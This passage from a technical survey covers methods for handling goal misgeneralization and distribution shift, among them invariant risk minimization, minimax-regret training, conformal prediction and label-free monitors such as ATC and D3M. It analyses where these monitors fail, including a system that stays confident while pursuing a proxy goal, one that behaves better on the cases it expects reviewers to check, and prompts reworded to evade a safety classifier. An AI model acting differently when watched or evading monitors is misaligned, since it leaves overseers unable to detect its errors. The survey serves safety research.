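A classifier of animals in photographs may learn that a sandy background suggests a camel. That works at some cameras and fails at others, whereas the shape of a camel is informative everywhere. Invariant risk minimization, or IRM, tries to keep only features whose relation to the label is the same in every training environment. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) gives the objective, which Arjovsky and co-authors proposed in 2019, as follows:

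minimize Σ_e L_e(w ∘ φ), such that for every training environment e, w minimizes L_e(w̄ ∘ φ) over all classifiers w̄.

Here φ turns the input into features, the classifier w turns the features into a prediction, and L_e is the average loss in environment e. The condition requires the same classifier to be the best one for those features in every environment. If φ kept the background, the best classifier for a desert camera would differ from the best one for a zoo camera, and the condition would fail. Checking the condition requires labels in every environment and a record of which environment each example came from.

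In practice, developers usually replace the strict condition with a penalty for violating it, but a small penalty in training guarantees little about environments far from the training ones. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) constructs a predictor that matches the ideal invariant predictor on nearly all training inputs and an ordinary one on the rest, so its penalty is tiny. In a new environment that is far enough away, it matches the ordinary predictor on almost every input and does about as badly as if developers had never used IRM.

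The results on *WILDS* were also discouraging:

| Test | Ordinary training, familiar data | Ordinary training, shifted data | Group DRO, shifted data | IRM, shifted data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumors, new hospital | 93.2 | 70.3 | 68.4 | 64.2 |
| Animals, new cameras | 47.0 | 31.0 | 23.9 | 15.1 |
| Land use, worst region | 48.6 | 32.3 | 30.8 | 30.0 |
| Toxic comments, worst group | 92.2 | 56.0 | 70.0 | 66.3 |

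All figures are accuracies in percent except those for animals, which are scores that weight rare and common species equally. Only the last row improved, and Koh and colleagues attribute IRM's gain there to their implementation sampling the minority group more often. These results are from 2020, and researchers have since proposed many variants. *Out-of-distribution Generalization for Total Variation based Invariant Risk Minimization* (2025) describes one, ZIN, that infers the environments from auxiliary information when nobody has recorded them.

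Langosco and colleagues suggest that learning invariant predictors across diverse environments might help with misgeneralized goals. This would not have helped in the original CoinRun. If each level counts as an environment, the right-hand end predicts the reward as reliably as the coin does in all 100,000, so a predictor based on either one satisfies the invariance condition. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) could reject the wrong goal only if some environments placed the coin somewhere other than the right-hand end.

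### Adversarial training

Adversarial training protects a model against tiny changes to its input that cause it to make mistakes. Its objective is

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(f_θ(x + δ), y).

For each training image x, the algorithm searches for the change δ, no larger than ε, that raises the loss most. It then trains the model to give the original label y for the altered image. A common limit for small photographs is 8/255, which allows each color value to move by up to 8 steps on a scale of 255. The method applies one label to every image within the limit, which assumes that no change that small alters the right answer.

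Even on this narrow problem, progress has been slow. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reported 74% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. It predicted that accuracy would level off at about 90%, based on how it grew with more data and larger models. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models from a public catalog whose entries run to 2024. The most robust CIFAR-10 model correctly classified 75.28% of images under attack and 93.6% of unaltered images, while the best ordinary model correctly classified 99.5% of unaltered images. Robust models were on average 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images than ordinary models of the same or a similar design, depending on the test.

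Without a label, the algorithm has no loss to maximize. A developer could use the model's own prediction as the label, but this would train the model to repeat its mistakes consistently.

The assumption about labels also limits what adversarial training can do about a wrong goal. Moving the coin changes the correct action, so the method excludes it. An adversarially trained CoinRun agent would probably learn to keep running to the right despite visual noise, which would make it more robust without changing its goal.

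### Minimax-regret training

Placing the coin at random during training helped CoinRun agents, but a little variation is not always enough. Langosco and colleagues trained other agents to find cheese in a maze, placing it at random within a region in the upper right corner. The agents kept relying on its location until the region was quite large. Developers who don't know which feature to vary need a way to find it.

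Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, propose such a search. Let V(π; θ) be the expected reward of an agent's policy π in level θ, with later rewards counting for somewhat less. (The letter θ now stands for a level, not for a model's numbers.) The regret is the shortfall from the best policy for that level:

G(π; θ) = max over π′ of V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ).

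During training, an adversary then chooses levels to maximize the agent's regret, while the agent learns to minimize it. If the agent ignores the coin, levels with the coin in an unusual place have high regret, so the adversary picks more of them until the agent learns to get the coin. This does not require knowing which wrong goal the agent has. Regret also guides the search better than low reward, because an adversary looking for low reward could choose impossible levels, which have no regret and teach the agent nothing.

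Two theorems explain the advantage of minimizing worst-case regret over maximizing average reward. A level is revealing if pursuing the wrong goal there sacrifices the intended reward. Suppose rewards range from 0 to 1 and 1% of training levels are revealing. An agent that does perfectly on the other 99% and gets nothing on the revealing levels falls short of the best average reward by at most 0.01. Real training stops somewhere near the optimum, so with a tolerance of 0.01 it may produce this agent. The agent could then lose nearly all the reward in an environment where most levels are revealing. By contrast, if an agent's worst-case regret is within 0.01 of the minimum, its average reward is within 0.01 of the best possible for every mixture of levels the adversary could have chosen.

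The researchers tested the idea in three maze games. In the first, a mouse had to find cheese that was usually in the top left corner. In the second, the cheese was usually on a dish. In the third, the mouse collected keys to open chests, and only opening a chest earned a reward. Ordinary levels of the third game had 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key made sense, while most revealing levels had 10 keys and 3 chests. Revealing levels made up between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 of the training distribution, and the researchers also tested training with only revealing levels and with none for comparison.

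The baseline, domain randomization, sampled levels from that distribution. A second method stored high-regret levels and replayed them. A third, ACCEL, also edited stored levels to make similar ones. The replay methods estimated regret in one of two ways. One estimate subtracted the agent's recent average reward on a level from the highest reward it had achieved there. The other used an algorithm that solved the maze and computed the best possible reward exactly.

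Agents trained with domain randomization learned the wrong goal in the corner and chest games until about 10% of levels were revealing. In the dish game, 1% was enough to prevent this. In the corner game, all the regret-based methods produced the intended goal when 1% of levels were revealing, and some did with fewer. ACCEL with exact regret produced the intended goal in all three games at every nonzero share tested, down to 1 in 100,000.

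The exception was the chest game, where ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than domain randomization. An untrained agent seldom opens all three chests by luck, so the highest recorded reward stayed low and the agent's poor results looked close to the best achievable. The reward was correct and available, but the regret estimate did not reflect that a better result was possible.

These results extend only to cases where developers can train on revealing levels and the reward favors the intended goal on those levels. In the main experiments, ACCEL's edits could not turn an ordinary level into a revealing one, so it depended on revealing levels that turned up by chance. In a further test, edits that could create revealing levels prevented the wrong goal even when the original distribution had no such levels. But if a CoinRun level generator could never move the coin, the agents' regret would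 be zero everywhere and the adversary would find no revealing levels.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that rewards may be wrong in rare situations, which the adversary seeks out. If a reward learned from human ratings overlooked the agent's error, the agent's measured regret would be low. Still, this method is the most promising of the training methods for value errors, because it searches for situations that expose a wrong goal instead of requiring developers to know that goal in advance. It also needs no feedback after release.

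### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction expresses the uncertainty in each output rather than trying to prevent errors. It replaces a model's single guess with a set of answers that should contain the right one with a chosen probability, 1 − α.

The basic version first sets aside labeled cases for calibration. It scores each one by how badly the true answer fits the model's prediction, then sets a threshold that a share 1 − α of the scores do not exceed. For a new case, the prediction set contains every answer whose score is at or below the threshold. With 1,000 calibration cases and α = 0.1, the threshold is the 900th smallest score, and the set contains the right answer with probability 900/1,001, or about 90%.

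This guarantee requires the new case and the calibration cases to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of arrival is equally likely. A distribution shift breaks this condition. By then the method has used all its labels, so it keeps issuing sets with a nominal coverage of 90%, whatever their actual coverage.

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, repair this with feedback. After each prediction, they update the error level:

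α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t),

where err_t is 1 if the set missed the right answer and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, a miss lowers α_t by 0.0045, which makes the next set larger. A hit raises it by 0.0005, so nine hits cancel one miss. Over T rounds, the share of misses differs from α by at most

(max(α_1, 1 − α_1) + γ) / (Tγ),

no matter how the data change. If α_1 is 0.1, this is about 0.18 after 1,000 rounds and 0.018 after 10,000, so the promise becomes useful only over long periods. It also concerns the average, and a method could satisfy it with a run of hits followed by a run of misses.

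Gibbs and Candès tested the method on the volatility of stock prices, for which the market provided a label every trading day. During the 2008 financial crisis, sets with a fixed error level failed to cover the volatility of Fannie Mae, an American mortgage company, while the coverage of the adaptive sets stayed near the 90% target.

The update rule has no err_t when nobody learns the right answer. If the software skips the update, α_t stays fixed and the method is no longer adaptive. Counting each missing answer as a success, as banks do with undisputed payments, is worse. Starting from 0.1, α_t would then rise by 0.0005 a round. After 800 rounds it would reach 0.5, where the sets should miss the right answer half the time even without any shift. After 1,800 rounds the sets would be empty.

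Researchers are now working on methods that use weaker feedback. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) handles labels that arrive late. *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control* (2026) considers an operator who must choose which predictions to track until their labels arrive, because tracking all of them isn't possible. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) treats the case in which the true label appears only if the prediction set contains it. All three still need some information about released predictions.

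A developer might apply conformal prediction to CoinRun by adding a monitor that predicts whether the agent will get the coin. If the monitor received the game's score, its predictions would start to be wrong once the coin moved, and its prediction sets would widen to include both "yes" and "no." That would be a useful warning, though the agent would still run to the right. Without the score, the monitor would keep predicting success.

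### Active learning and retraining

When deployment provides no labels, developers can collect some through active learning, in which an algorithm selects cases for a person or a better model to label. It often selects the cases the current model is least certain about. But *OODBench* notes that deep learning models often make false predictions with high confidence on shifted data, and a rule that selects uncertain cases would miss these errors.

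Random selection avoids this problem. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) studies a setting in which the algorithm either issues a prediction set or sends the case to be labeled, so no issued prediction receives feedback. Over T cases, it sends each one for labeling with probability T^(−1/3). Each label shows how every candidate threshold for the prediction sets would have performed on that case, and the algorithm gradually favors the better thresholds. Because the labeled cases are chosen at random, they represent the unlabeled cases without bias.

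The expected coverage is at least

β − (2√(ln M) + 1) / T^(1/3),

where the user chooses β, and cases sent for labeling count as misses. With a million cases and 32 thresholds, the algorithm labels about 1% of cases, or 10,000, and coverage falls below β by at most 0.05 in expectation. With 8,000 cases, it labels 5%, and the possible shortfall is 0.24. The guarantee is therefore weak for small deployments.

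The method worked better in practice than this suggests. Skalse and colleagues tested it on a monitor that sorts prompts to language models into "safe" and 13 categories of risk. The underlying classifier was trained on ordinary prompts. Its accuracy was 78.5% on ordinary prompts and 59.1% on prompts reworded to evade it. The algorithm received labels for about 5% of prompts. At similar coverage, the algorithm's prediction sets were somewhat larger than those of Gibbs and Candès's method, which received every label. With 64 thresholds and β = 0.75, the sets for reworded prompts had 72.1% coverage and contained about three of the 14 categories on average.

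Skalse and colleagues prove that in the worst case, clever selection cannot improve on random selection at a fixed rate, though it may still help when the data have some pattern to exploit. Their guarantees also assume that the data do not react to the algorithm's choices, which would be false if a system could tell which cases would go to a reviewer and behaved better on those. They further assume that the labels are correct, which would be false if the reviewer could not recognize the error.

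In CoinRun, scoring a random 5% of episodes would soon reveal the problem. Abdel Sadek and colleagues attribute an alternative to Trinh and co-authors (2024), in which the agent detects an unfamiliar situation and pays to ask an expert for the best action. This could work if the agent recognized a coin in an odd place as unfamiliar.

Once developers have labels or rewards from the new conditions, they can retrain the model. More training on CoinRun's original levels would reinforce the wrong goal, while training on levels with scattered coins would correct it. The result is less predictable when the old and new goals share a feature. When Brown and Young trained maze agents on two goals in succession, the agents came to rely more on a feature both goals shared, such as color. They then relied much less on the second goal's new feature than they would have if the goals had shared nothing.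 If this holds for larger systems, retraining on examples in which the old proxy still accompanies the intended goal could strengthen the proxy.

In the table below, only the last three methods depend on labels or rewards gathered during deployment.

| Method | Signal needed | When it is needed | What happens with a value error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeled tests on shifted data | Labels or a score from the new conditions | Before release | The score falls only if the test separates the wrong goal from the intended one |
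| Worst-group training | A label and a group for every training example | Before release | The error remains if the wrong goal works in every group |
| Invariant risk minimization | A label and an environment for every training example | Before release | The error remains if the wrong goal works equally well in every environment |
| Adversarial training | Labels that stay correct under small changes | Before release | The error remains, and the system may pursue the wrong goal more reliably |
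| Minimax-regret training | A reward that is right in rare situations, and an estimate of the best achievable reward | Before release | Training corrects the error if the adversary can reach revealing levels |
| Conformal prediction, basic | Labeled calibration cases that resemble the new ones | Before release | The sets keep their nominal coverage, and nothing signals the error |
| Conformal prediction, online | A report of whether each set contained the right answer | During deployment | The sets widen if someone reports the misses, but the goal does not change |
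| Active learning | Correct labels for selected cases | During deployment | Developers find the error if a selected case shows it and the labeler recognizes it |
| Retraining | New labels or rewards from the changed conditions | During deployment, repeatedly | The error remains, or grows, if the new data also reward the wrong goal |

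## Monitoring methods that need few labels or none

Some methods estimate a deployed model's performance from its inputs and outputs, using labels only before release or only a few afterward. They work well on many ordinary distribution shifts, so they are the best evidence against the claim that robustness depends on labels. They rely on signals that tend to accompany errors, such as low confidence or disagreement between models. A system that confidently pursues a proxy goal may not produce these signals.

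### Estimating accuracy from confidence

A classifier usually outputs a probability for each possible answer, and the largest can serve as its confidence. The simplest way to estimate accuracy without labels is to average this confidence over new inputs, assuming that a model that is 90% confident is right 90% of the time. This often fails after a shift in the data, because confidence that matches accuracy on familiar data seldom matches it on unfamiliar data. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) found that average confidence was off from the true accuracy on satellite images by 12.8 percentage points, compared with 2.7 for their own method, average thresholded confidence (ATC).

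ATC has three steps:

1. Before release, the developer runs the model on labeled cases that it did not train on, and records its error rate and a confidence score for each case.
2. The developer picks a threshold t such that the share of these cases scoring below t equals the error rate.
3. After release, the developer runs the model on unlabeled inputs. The share scoring below t is the estimated error rate.

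Suppose a model gets 50 of 1,000 labeled cases wrong. The developer sets the threshold just above the 50th lowest score. If 1,700 of 10,000 new inputs score below it, the estimated error rate is 17%. The 50 lowest-scoring labeled cases need not be the 50 errors. If ten of them are correct, ten errors must have scored above the threshold. The estimate remains accurate after a shift in the inputs as long as the number of correct cases below the threshold still equals the number of errors above it.

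ATC's score can be the model's largest probability or its negative entropy, Σ p ln p, which is higher when the model puts nearly all its probability on one answer. With negative entropy, the average gap between estimated and true accuracy was 0.8 points on newly collected versions of ImageNet (a large set of labeled photographs), 1.6 points on product reviews, and 3.9 points on CIFAR-10 photographs with artificial noise and blur. ATC's gap was larger, about 7 points, on the online comments from *WILDS*.

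It also did less well when the new data contained kinds of things missing from training. For example, a classifier might learn the category "dog" from some breeds and then be tested on others. Garg and colleagues used four such tests, which Santurkar and co-authors had built from ImageNet, and compared the results with those from shifts that left the kinds unchanged. The table gives the average gap in percentage points for this method and for a rival that estimates error from how often two separately trained models disagree.

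| Test | ATC, familiar kinds | ATC, new kinds | Two-model disagreement, new kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-13 | 4.2 | 6.6 | 20.6 |
| Entity-30 | 7.6 | 10.6 | 23.2 |
| Living-17 | 4.2 | 11.4 | 23.5 |
| Nonliving-26 | 10.3 | 18.3 | 29.6 |

A simplified problem helps explain why ATC can work even for a model that has partly learned the wrong thing. Each input has one feature that always determines the label and a second, spurious feature that agrees with the label in only some training cases. A simple classifier relies on both. If the spurious feature agrees with the label less often after release, accuracy falls, and Garg and colleagues prove that ATC tracks the fall, however large it is. When the two features conflict, they pull the classifier in opposite directions, and the developer can see from such cases in the training data how low confidence goes along with error.

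The proof therefore requires enough labeled cases in which the features conflict. For 95% confidence, the theorem requires at least 8.8/(1 − p)² labeled cases, which is about 880 if p is 0.9 and about 88,000 if p is 0.99. No number is enough if p is 1, as it was in CoinRun's original levels, where the coin was always at the right-hand end.

### Alarms based on disagreement

A developer may not need an accuracy figure if an alarm goes off when the model gets worse. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (2025), by Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, proposes such an alarm, called Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring (D3M). It relies on the fact that many different models fit the same training data. These models mostly agree on inputs like the ones they trained on but may disagree on unfamiliar ones.

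D3M also has three steps:

1. **Train.** A neural network turns each input into features, and its last layer turns the features into a probability distribution over possible outputs. The average of this distribution gives the model's official prediction. Random draws from it stand in for alternative models.
2. **Calibrate.** The developer takes a batch of m familiar inputs, without labels. For each of K sets of random draws, the developer computes the share of the batch on which the draws differ from the official predictions, and keeps the largest share. Repeating this for many batches shows what level of disagreement is normal.
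3. **Deploy.** The developer computes the same figure for a batch of m new inputs. The alarm goes off if it reaches the top α of the normal values.

With α = 0.1, about one batch in ten should set off a false alarm when nothing has changed. A hospital that checked one batch a week would get about five false alarms a year.

Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on three shifts known to harm the model: heart-disease records from different hospitals, a newly collected version of CIFAR-10, and the tumor slides from *WILDS*. They kept the false-alarm rate on familiar data below 10%. The table shows how often the alarm went off, along with results for Detectron, an older method that trains new models to disagree at each check.

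| Shift | D3M, 10 inputs | D3M, 20 inputs | D3M, 50 inputs | Detectron, 50 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 38% | 25% | 69% | 82% |
| New CIFAR-10 | 40% | 45% | 74% | 83% |
| Tumor slides | 89% | 93% | 99% | 96% |

These are good results for so few inputs and no labels, though the heart-disease figures are noisy. With 50 inputs, the heart-disease detection rate had a standard deviation of 33 points across ten runs. Detectron usually did somewhat better, but unlike D3M, it needs the original training data at every check, and a hospital may not be allowed to keep patient records for that purpose.

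An alarm of this kind is more useful if harmless changes don't set it off. Leest and colleagues note that engineers often track changes in the input data instead of performance, although the two are only weakly correlated. Nguyen and colleagues tested how D3M responds to harmless and harmful changes, using a model that predicted whether a hospital patient would die within 14 days. When they trained the model on records from before 2018 and ran it on later ones, its performance barely fell and D3M seldom raised an alarm. Its performance fell clearly when they trained it on patients aged 18 to 52 and then added patients of other ages, and D3M detected that change.

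### What unlabeled inputs can establish

ATC and D3M both need what a developer can see to be connected to whether the model is right. Garg and colleagues' Proposition 1 shows why this connection has to be assumed. Let p_s(x, y) be the joint distribution of inputs and labels in training, p_t(x) the distribution of inputs in deployment, and p_t(y | x) the probability of each label given the input in deployment. If the classifier could be any classifier, its accuracy in deployment is identifiable (the available information allows only one value) if and only if p_s(x, y), p_t(x) and the assumptions about the shift determine p_t(y | x) uniquely.

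Anyone who knows which inputs arrive and how likely each label is for each input can calculate any classifier's error rate. Conversely, calculating the error rate of every possible classifier requires knowing those label probabilities. Suppose two different relations between inputs and labels fit everything the developer knows. Under one, 70% of a certain kind of payment is fraudulent, and under the other, 40%. A classifier that labels all these payments as legitimate is wrong about 70% of them in the first case and 40% in the second, and no calculation on the developer's data can show which error rate is correct. The general proof constructs a similar classifier for any two relations that differ.

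The proposition means that collecting more unlabeled inputs cannot replace the assumption. A label-free estimate can still be right, because a particular classifier may have the same accuracy under all the relations that fit, and an assumption may be true even if nobody can check it.

The most common assumption is covariate shift. It has two parts:

- The relation between inputs and labels stays the same, so p_t(y | x) = p_s(y | x).
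- Every kind of input that occurs in deployment also occurred in training. This is the support condition, since the support of a distribution is the set of inputs to which it gives positive probability.

Under covariate shift, a developer can estimate the new error rate by giving more weight to labeled cases of the kinds that have become more common:

error in deployment = average over training cases of [p_t(x) / p_s(x)] × 1{f(x) ≠ y},

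where the last factor is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. Suppose 90% of a bank's training payments were domestic and 10% foreign, and its classifier gets 2% of the domestic ones and 10% of the foreign ones wrong. Its error rate is 2.8%. If half of all payments are now foreign, each foreign case gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5 and each domestic case a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. The estimated error rate is 6%, and the bank needed no new labels to calculate it.

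ATC can fail even under covariate shift. In the simplified problem with two features, Garg and colleagues describe a shift that narrows the range of the reliable feature. Every new input still lies within the training range, so reweighting could in principle estimate the accuracy correctly, but ATC overestimates it.

Assuming the wrong kind of shift can be worse than assuming no shift. In Leest and colleagues' music-streaming example, recorded activity can drop because people listen less or because a database join has failed. They estimated the model's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision with the share of departing subscribers the model identifies. When listeners' behavior had changed, the reweighting estimate was off by 0.01 on average, compared with 0.12 for an estimate that assumed no change. When a join had failed, the reweighting estimate was off by 0.16, compared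 with 0.09 for the no-change estimate. A method that assumed a recording fault was off by 0.05 when a join had failed and by 0.41 when behavior had changed.

Weaker assumptions are sometimes enough to estimate performance without new labels. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2022) lets the labels and a few features change together, as long as the other features keep the same distribution for any given combination of label and changed features. For example, the share of customers who leave a company might rise in some states and fall in others, while departing customers within each state look the same as before. Chen and colleagues prove that the unlabeled inputs then determine the new labels' distribution if the unchanged features distinguish the possibilities well enough, which is impossible if more than half the features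 may change. On real data, their method reduced the error of performance estimates by up to 66% compared with standard approaches. But because it reweights labeled training cases, it cannot account for kinds of cases that never occurred in training.

### Two goals that fit the same data

In a simplified version of CoinRun, the coin is at the right-hand end of type A levels and somewhere else in type B levels. All training levels are type A, while deployment is half A and half B. The agent always runs to the right-hand end and never picks up a coin on the way. The person monitoring it has the scores from training, but for deployment has only the levels and the agent's moves.

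The agent's accuracy is 100% if the intended goal is to reach the end of the level, but 50% if the goal is to get the coin, because the agent is then right on type A levels and wrong on type B levels. The training scores, the unlabeled levels and the agent's moves are the same under both goals, so the monitoring data fit 100% and 50% equally well, even with a million levels of each type.

The developers' goal, such as getting the coin, was the same in training and deployment, so a B level would have had the same correct outcome during training as it has now. The first part of covariate shift therefore holds. The support condition fails because training included no B levels. In the reweighting formula, the weight for a B level would be 0.5 divided by 0, and there are no labeled B levels to apply it to.

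Suppose the agent also fails on 5% of A levels, perhaps because it runs into an enemy, and the developer has a confidence score for each level. ATC sets the threshold so that 5% of training levels fall below it. If the agent is as confident on B levels as on A levels, about 5% of deployment levels will fall below the threshold, and ATC will estimate an error rate of about 5%. The true rate is 2.5% if the agent is right on all B levels and 52.5% if it is wrong on all of them. There is no particular reason to expect lower confidence on B levels, since the agent has learned to run right and can see how to do so.

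In theory, D3M has a better chance here. Nguyen and colleagues analyze an idealized version that searches through every model of a given type that does well on the training data. For CoinRun, these would include a model that runs right and one that goes for the coin. These two models agree on A and disagree on B, so the alarm would go off. This is an advantage over using confidence, because the search can find goals that the agent did not learn.

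However, the alarm would go off whether the agent was right or wrong on B. Developers would learn that their training data do not settle what the agent should do on these levels, but they would still have to find out what it should do. Nguyen and colleagues prove that disagreement implies a loss of accuracy only if the correct labels follow the same rule as before and disagreement rises by at least 2(κ + ε), where κ is an upper limit on how far the input distribution has moved, on a scale from 0 to 1, and ε is a small error rate. A shift from all A to half A and half B has a distance of 0.5, so the disagreement rate would have to rise by more than 100 percentage points, which is impossible. They also note that for very flexible models, the idealized test would count most shifts as harmful. A developer using it on a large neural network might get too many alarms to investigate.

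The practical version of D3M might miss the problem altogether. Its alternative models share the same features and differ only in the last layer. Nguyen and colleagues report that the sampled models mostly agree with the official prediction, so the researchers add randomness. If the network's features barely represent the coin, no choice of last layer will make the agent go for it. The CoinRun critic's estimates did not noticeably depend on a visible coin, which suggests that this could happen. When the largest disagreement does not rise after release, the detection rate is in theory at best on the order of the false-alarm rate, even with unlimited inputs.

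These methods catch many other failures. A blurred image, a new hospital's slides or an unfamiliar age group can lower a model's confidence or make it disagree with alternative models, and the developer can then investigate before any labels arrive. The methods could also catch a wrong goal if pursuing it led the system into situations it handled poorly. They are weakest when a system remains capable and confident, and goal misgeneralization by definition involves a system that remains capable.

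### Adapting to unlabeled inputs

Test-time adaptation changes the model after release rather than only monitoring it. One common form adjusts the model to lower the entropy, −Σ p ln p, of its predictions on the unlabeled inputs it receives, which in effect makes it more confident. This can help if the model's top answer is usually right and a shift in the inputs has only reduced the gap in probability between that answer and the others.

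Without labels, the adaptation cannot distinguish a correct leading answer from a wrong one. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.9 to the wrong one of two answers. Raising this to 0.99 lowers the entropy from 0.33 to 0.06, which is the adaptation's objective, but doubles the log loss, which depends on the label, from 2.3 to 4.6. A monitor that uses a confidence threshold set before release would then also report fewer errors, because the adapted model is more confident. For a value error on B levels, adaptation could therefore both strengthen the error and hide it from the monitor.

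### Correcting machine labels with a few true ones

Proposition 1 assumes that no labels come from deployment, but even a few can make a large difference. In the A/B example, the developers could not detect the problem from even a million unlabeled levels. If they score ten random deployment levels, they will almost certainly see it, because an agent with a 52.5% error rate has only about a 0.06% chance of getting all ten right.

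Smaller changes in the error rate take many more labels to detect, and labels are often expensive. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine a small number of true labels with many labels produced by another model. At each time step, they estimate the error rate as

One estimate of a system's error rate starts with its error rate on unlabeled cases, as measured by machine labels. It then adds the error rate on labeled cases as measured by true labels, and subtracts the error rate on those same labeled cases as measured by machine labels.

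The last two terms correct for the machine labeler's mistakes. Suppose a machine labeler in the A/B example always counts running right as correct. It finds errors in 3% of the unlabeled levels. On 100 levels that people have also scored, it finds 2 errors and the people find 53. The corrected estimate is 3 + 53 − 2 = 54%, close to the true 52.5%. The estimate is correct on average however bad the machine labeler is, because its mistakes are added once and subtracted once.

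Before release, the developer calculates an upper bound on the normal error rate, and afterward keeps updating a lower bound on the average error rate since release. The alarm goes off when the lower bound exceeds the upper one by more than a chosen tolerance. Because the bounds hold simultaneously at all times, the developer can check as often as they like without increasing the risk of a false alarm. In most of their experiments, Zhang and colleagues set a 25% limit on the probability that the alarm would ever go off without a harmful shift. This limit holds regardless of the quality of the machine labels.

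The alarm is based on the average error rate since release, so a long period with few errors delays it. If the error rate is 5% for 1,000 steps and then jumps to 52.5%, the average takes another 118 steps to pass 10%, even if the developer knows every label.

Each step of the main experiments supplied one true label and 15 unlabeled inputs. Zhang and colleagues first monitored an image classifier while they gradually added noise to CIFAR-10 photographs. They then monitored a small language model that answered multiple-choice and other questions, which were harder from step 200 on. The table shows when each alarm went off, on average.

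| Task | Error rate passes the limit | True labels plus machine labels | True labels only | No true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy photographs | Step 600 | About step 760 | About step 800 | No alarm |
| Harder questions | Step 280 | About step 500 | About step 530 | Not reported |

The machine labels help a little. On the photographs, using more than 11,000 of them reduced the number of true labels needed by about 40. A better labeler helps more. When GPT-4.1 labeled the language model's answers, the alarm went off at about step 450, and the wait after step 280 was about a third shorter than with true labels alone. The false-alarm rate in this task stayed below its target of 15%.

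The method that used no true labels failed to raise an alarm on the photographs within the time tested. It counts the predictions that look uncertain and subtracts the number of correct predictions that looked uncertain before release. If a system makes its errors confidently, the count stays too low to trigger an alarm.

A poor machine labeler can even slow detection, because adding its labels widens the range of values the estimate can take, which loosens the bound. Zhang and colleagues handle this by multiplying both machine terms by a weight η, which they update from past data. The best weight is

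η = Cov(u, ũ) / [(1 + n/N) Var(ũ)],

where u is the loss by the true label, ũ is the loss by the machine label, and n and N are the numbers of labeled and unlabeled cases. If the machine labeler's verdicts are unrelated to the true ones, the covariance is zero and the method relies on the true labels alone. In the A/B example, the weight would be small, since the labeler misses nearly all the errors.

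All of this assumes that the labels are correct. In CoinRun the game's score supplies them, but for many systems a person has to decide whether an output was right. Suppose reviewers recognize every error on A levels and a share q of the errors on B levels. They will then measure an error rate of 2.5% + 50% × q. If q is 0.5, they will find errors in more than a quarter of the levels, which is more than enough to raise an alarm. If q is 0, they will measure 2.5%, the same rate they would measure if the agent were right on every B level, and labeling more levels will only make them more confident in that figure.

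## Learning theory for cases where the loss is not observed

In the simplified version of CoinRun, scoring ten random levels would almost certainly expose an error that a million unlabeled levels could not. Partial monitoring is a branch of learning theory that covers such problems. A learner repeatedly chooses an action and suffers a loss, but sees only a feedback symbol, which may not be informative. The aim is to determine how much more the learner must lose than someone who knew the best action from the start.

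### A spam filter that cannot see its mistakes

*Cleaning up the neighborhood* (Lattimore and Szepesvári, 2018) describes partial monitoring as a game of n rounds. Before the game starts, an adversary secretly chooses an outcome for every round. The learner then chooses one action per round. The loss matrix L gives the loss L_ai of action a when the outcome is i, and the feedback matrix Φ gives the symbol Φ_ai that the learner sees. The learner knows both matrices in advance but not the outcomes. Its regret is its total loss minus the total loss of the best single action in hindsight.

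Their example is a simple spam filter. The outcome is the type of email, and the filter has three actions:

| Action | Loss if spam | Loss if genuine | Symbol if spam | Symbol if genuine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Spam" | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "Not spam" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| "Don't know" | c | c | 1 | 2 |

A wrong guess has a loss of 1, and both guesses produce symbol 1 whatever the type of email, so the filter learns nothing from guessing. "Don't know" always has a loss of c, perhaps because the recipient has to label the email, but its symbol reveals the type of email.

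Suppose first that the filter has only the two guesses. It receives symbol 1 every time, so its guesses cannot depend on what the emails were. Let k be the average number of times it guesses "spam" over a million emails. On average, it makes k mistakes if every email is genuine and 1,000,000 − k if every email is spam. At least one of these numbers is 500,000 or more, although the best single action makes no mistakes in either case. The worst-case regret therefore grows in proportion to n, and the game is "hopeless."

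Adding "don't know" makes the game learnable, at a rate that depends on the price:

- If c is above 1/2, the worst-case regret is of order n^(2/3), or about 10,000 for a million emails.
- If c is above 0 and at most 1/2, it is of order n^(1/2), or about 1,000.
- If asking is free, the filter can ask every time and have no regret.

These figures ignore constants, and the middle one also ignores logarithmic factors.

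A rough calculation explains the rate when c is above 1/2. The better of the two guesses is wrong at most half the time, so asking always has a higher expected loss than making that guess. The filter still has to ask occasionally to find out which guess is better. After m questions, its estimate of the share of spam is off by roughly 1/√m. If the true share is within about that distance of one half, the filter may choose the worse guess, which adds roughly 1/√m mistakes per email. Over n emails, the questions and the extra mistakes add a loss of about m + n/√m, which is smallest when m is around n^(2/3). With a million emails, 10,000 questions leave an error of about 1% in the estimate, which can lead to about 10,000 extra mistakes.

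Regret is lower when asking adds little loss, because asking can then be the best action. If c is 0.3, the filter should ask whenever between 30% and 70% of emails are spam, since either guess would be wrong more than 30% of the time. It is hard to tell whether asking or guessing is better only when the share is close to 30% or 70%. Both then have nearly the same expected loss, so a long period of asking adds little regret.

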